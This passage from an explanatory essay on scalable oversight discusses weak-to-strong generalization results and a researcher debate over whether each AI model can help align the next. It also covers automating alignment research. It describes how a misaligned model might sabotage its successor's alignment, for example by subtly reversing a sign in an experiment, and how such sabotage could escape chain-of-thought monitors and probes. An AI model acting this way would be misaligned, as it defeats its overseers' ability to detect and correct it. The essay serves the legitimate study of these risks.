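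Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, replaced the human supervisor with a small model. They trained a weak model on correct answers, let it label new examples, mistakes included, and trained a much stronger model on those labels. For comparison, they trained another copy of the strong model on correct labels. Their measure of success was

(student − weak supervisor) ÷ (strong model with correct labels − weak supervisor).

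If the supervisor scores 60, the student 75 and the strong model trained on correct labels 90, the student has recovered half the gap. The researchers found that GPT-4 recovered about half the gap on language tasks when a GPT-2-level model supervised it. Adding a training term that rewarded the student for being confident, even when it disagreed with its supervisor, raised the share recovered to nearly 80 per cent. On chess puzzles, the best method was to pass the supervision up through models of intermediate size, which gives some support to proceeding in small steps.

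The student can do better than its teacher because it has already learned most of what it needs, and the labels only have to show which task to do. But the method worked poorly for predicting which answers people would prefer, the test closest to an overseer's job. Burns and colleagues also warned that their set-up may be too easy. Their models were trained on plenty of text by people who were good at these tasks, but no such text exists for superhuman work. A future model may also be very good at imitating people, including their mistakes, whereas GPT-4 had little training in imitating GPT-2.

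*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) attributes the method's limits mainly to the weak model and the training objective. A strong student that trains for too long on weak labels learns the errors in them. The paper also proves that, for one kind of task and under certain assumptions, the student outperforms its teacher by at least as much as the two disagree.

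In Christiano's scheme the supervisor should be stronger than the student, so these experiments test a fallback for when amplification fails to make it stronger. They also measure only whether the student uses its knowledge, not whether it means well. A student that wanted the downstream bridge would have a reason to learn where its supervisor makes mistakes.

### The dispute over growing gaps

In November 2025, Hubinger, who now works at Anthropic, used these experiments in an argument about the inductive step in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*. He thought current models were fairly well aligned. But people can still read and judge what these models do, so he argued that developers had not yet faced the hard part of the problem, which is overseeing systems whose work is too complex for people to follow.

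Adrià Garriga-Alonso, another alignment researcher, replied in the discussion with an argument close to Christiano's. He argued that an aligned model N can help align model N+1. For most of its training, N+1 is less capable than N, so developers can give it good values early and preserve them. He thought the base case held because Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus was well aligned. He also thought the sandwiching study had tested the inductive step, which he said "worked wonderfully".

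In the study, the assistant that helped the participants was the same model whose knowledge they were trying to use. No stronger model was involved, so the study doesn't support Garriga-Alonso's description of it as weak people, helped by AIs with some expertise, supervising a stronger misaligned model. Because nobody trained a successor, the study also can't show whether good behaviour passes from one model to the next.

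Other commenters offered a more modest explanation for the good scores, which was that the model knew more facts or had the whole story in front of it, while the people were better at reading and reasoning. In one transcript read by a participant in the discussion, the model quoted a passage to support its answer, and the person using the model noticed that the passage supported a different answer. Follow-up work also found that people were less likely to be right about the exam questions when their conversation with the model went beyond one exchange. They may have answered what they knew and accepted the model's answer to the rest. If the model were better at everything, an overseer couldn't gain in this way and would need another kind of advantage, such as the extra computation that amplification provides.

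Hubinger agreed that using each model to align the next was the main hope, and that it had a reasonable chance of working. But he thought AI ability was growing exponentially, so the gap between one model and the next would keep widening. He added that Anthropic still relied heavily on people to catch alignment problems.

A third researcher, who had worked on the Epoch Capabilities Index (a measure that combines many benchmarks), asked what units Hubinger was using. Any exponential curve becomes a straight line on a logarithmic scale. Elo scores and the Epoch index had both risen roughly in a straight line over time. Even METR's measurements, in which the length of task that models can complete doubles at regular intervals, needn't imply a widening gap. Suppose a model completes one-hour tasks half the time. If someone splits a two-hour task into two one-hour pieces, the model completes both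 a quarter of the time. A successor that can handle tasks twice as long completes the whole task half the time. That gap, between a quarter and a half, is the same at every doubling.

Hubinger answered that the task at issue, overseeing a more capable system, may not always split into pieces like that. He also noted that AI revenue was growing exponentially, which he took as a sign that the amount of human work AI could do was growing in the same way.

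In Engels and colleagues' model, the chance of success stays the same at every step if successive models stay the same number of Elo points apart and overseers gain as much from ability as the models they oversee. If the gaps widen, that chance falls, as in the example where failures double every round and ten rounds succeed 28 per cent of the time. Even a constant chance can be low, and the chances multiply across steps, so the overall chance of success falls with each added step. The dispute over the choice of scale therefore bears on whether later steps will be harder than earlier ones, but it can't settle how likely the first step is to succeed.

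Garriga-Alonso conceded that Anthropic's reliance on human review should reduce confidence in his view, though he had expected it. He thought a proper test might have to wait for superhuman models, or use a weak model to oversee a somewhat stronger one.

### Leaving alignment research to the models

If developers can't solve the hard problems, they could have the best model they trust do the research. This is the limited plan that Armstrong welcomed. Hubinger called it a very good plan in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, but he thought people should still work on the hard problems now. People will probably still be doing much of the research when those problems arrive, and a race between companies may leave little time. Developers also have to align the automated researcher, which may require solving some of the problems they want it to work on. And people can't judge the model's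 research if nobody has worked on those problems.

He worried most about sabotage. If people ask a misaligned model to help design its successor, it can align the successor with itself and leave seizing power to that more capable system. This is the faulty model in the earlier example, which removes the 50% chance of recovery.

Garriga-Alonso expected other models to catch sabotage by reading the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it acts. He also expected probes, simple detectors trained on a model's internal activity, to reveal deception. Hubinger thought the chain of thought would help only when a model needed to write its plan down. A model might spoil an experiment just by reversing a plus or minus sign, which takes very little reasoning. The researcher who had questioned his units replied that a model would have to reason much more if developers cross-checked its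 results and set traps for it, and that limiting sabotage to what a model can do without writing anything down would already be valuable.

Reading a model's reasoning may also become less useful. In September 2026, OpenAI stated that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor. This is a reason not to assume that readable reasoning will remain a safeguard from one model to the next, though it doesn't show that the model is hiding anything or that an amplified team couldn't oversee it by other means.

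Some people in the field have nevertheless become more hopeful. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that Garriga-Alonso left his job in AI safety because he saw "no point" in more speculative work on alignment, and that David Dalrymple, a programme director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction from 40–50 per cent to 5–8 per cent, even if alignment research makes no further progress. These are informed judgements, but neither tests whether one model can vouch for the next. Transformer itself is less hopeful and describes some of the biggest problems as far from solved.

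Hubinger suggests getting such evidence before it is needed by deliberately building models with a known flaw, which he calls model organisms. Researchers can then test whether a method of training and oversight removes the flaw when the overseers don't know what it is. Because the researchers planted the flaw, they know what to check for, which developers won't know for A[50]. Hubinger expects that once people can no longer judge a finished model directly, the best evidence for a training method will have to come from trials like these. Researchers could run the trials over several rounds, with each model helping to check the next, to measure the failure rate per step that the calculations above assumed. The trials would still cover only the kinds of flaw that people know how to plant.
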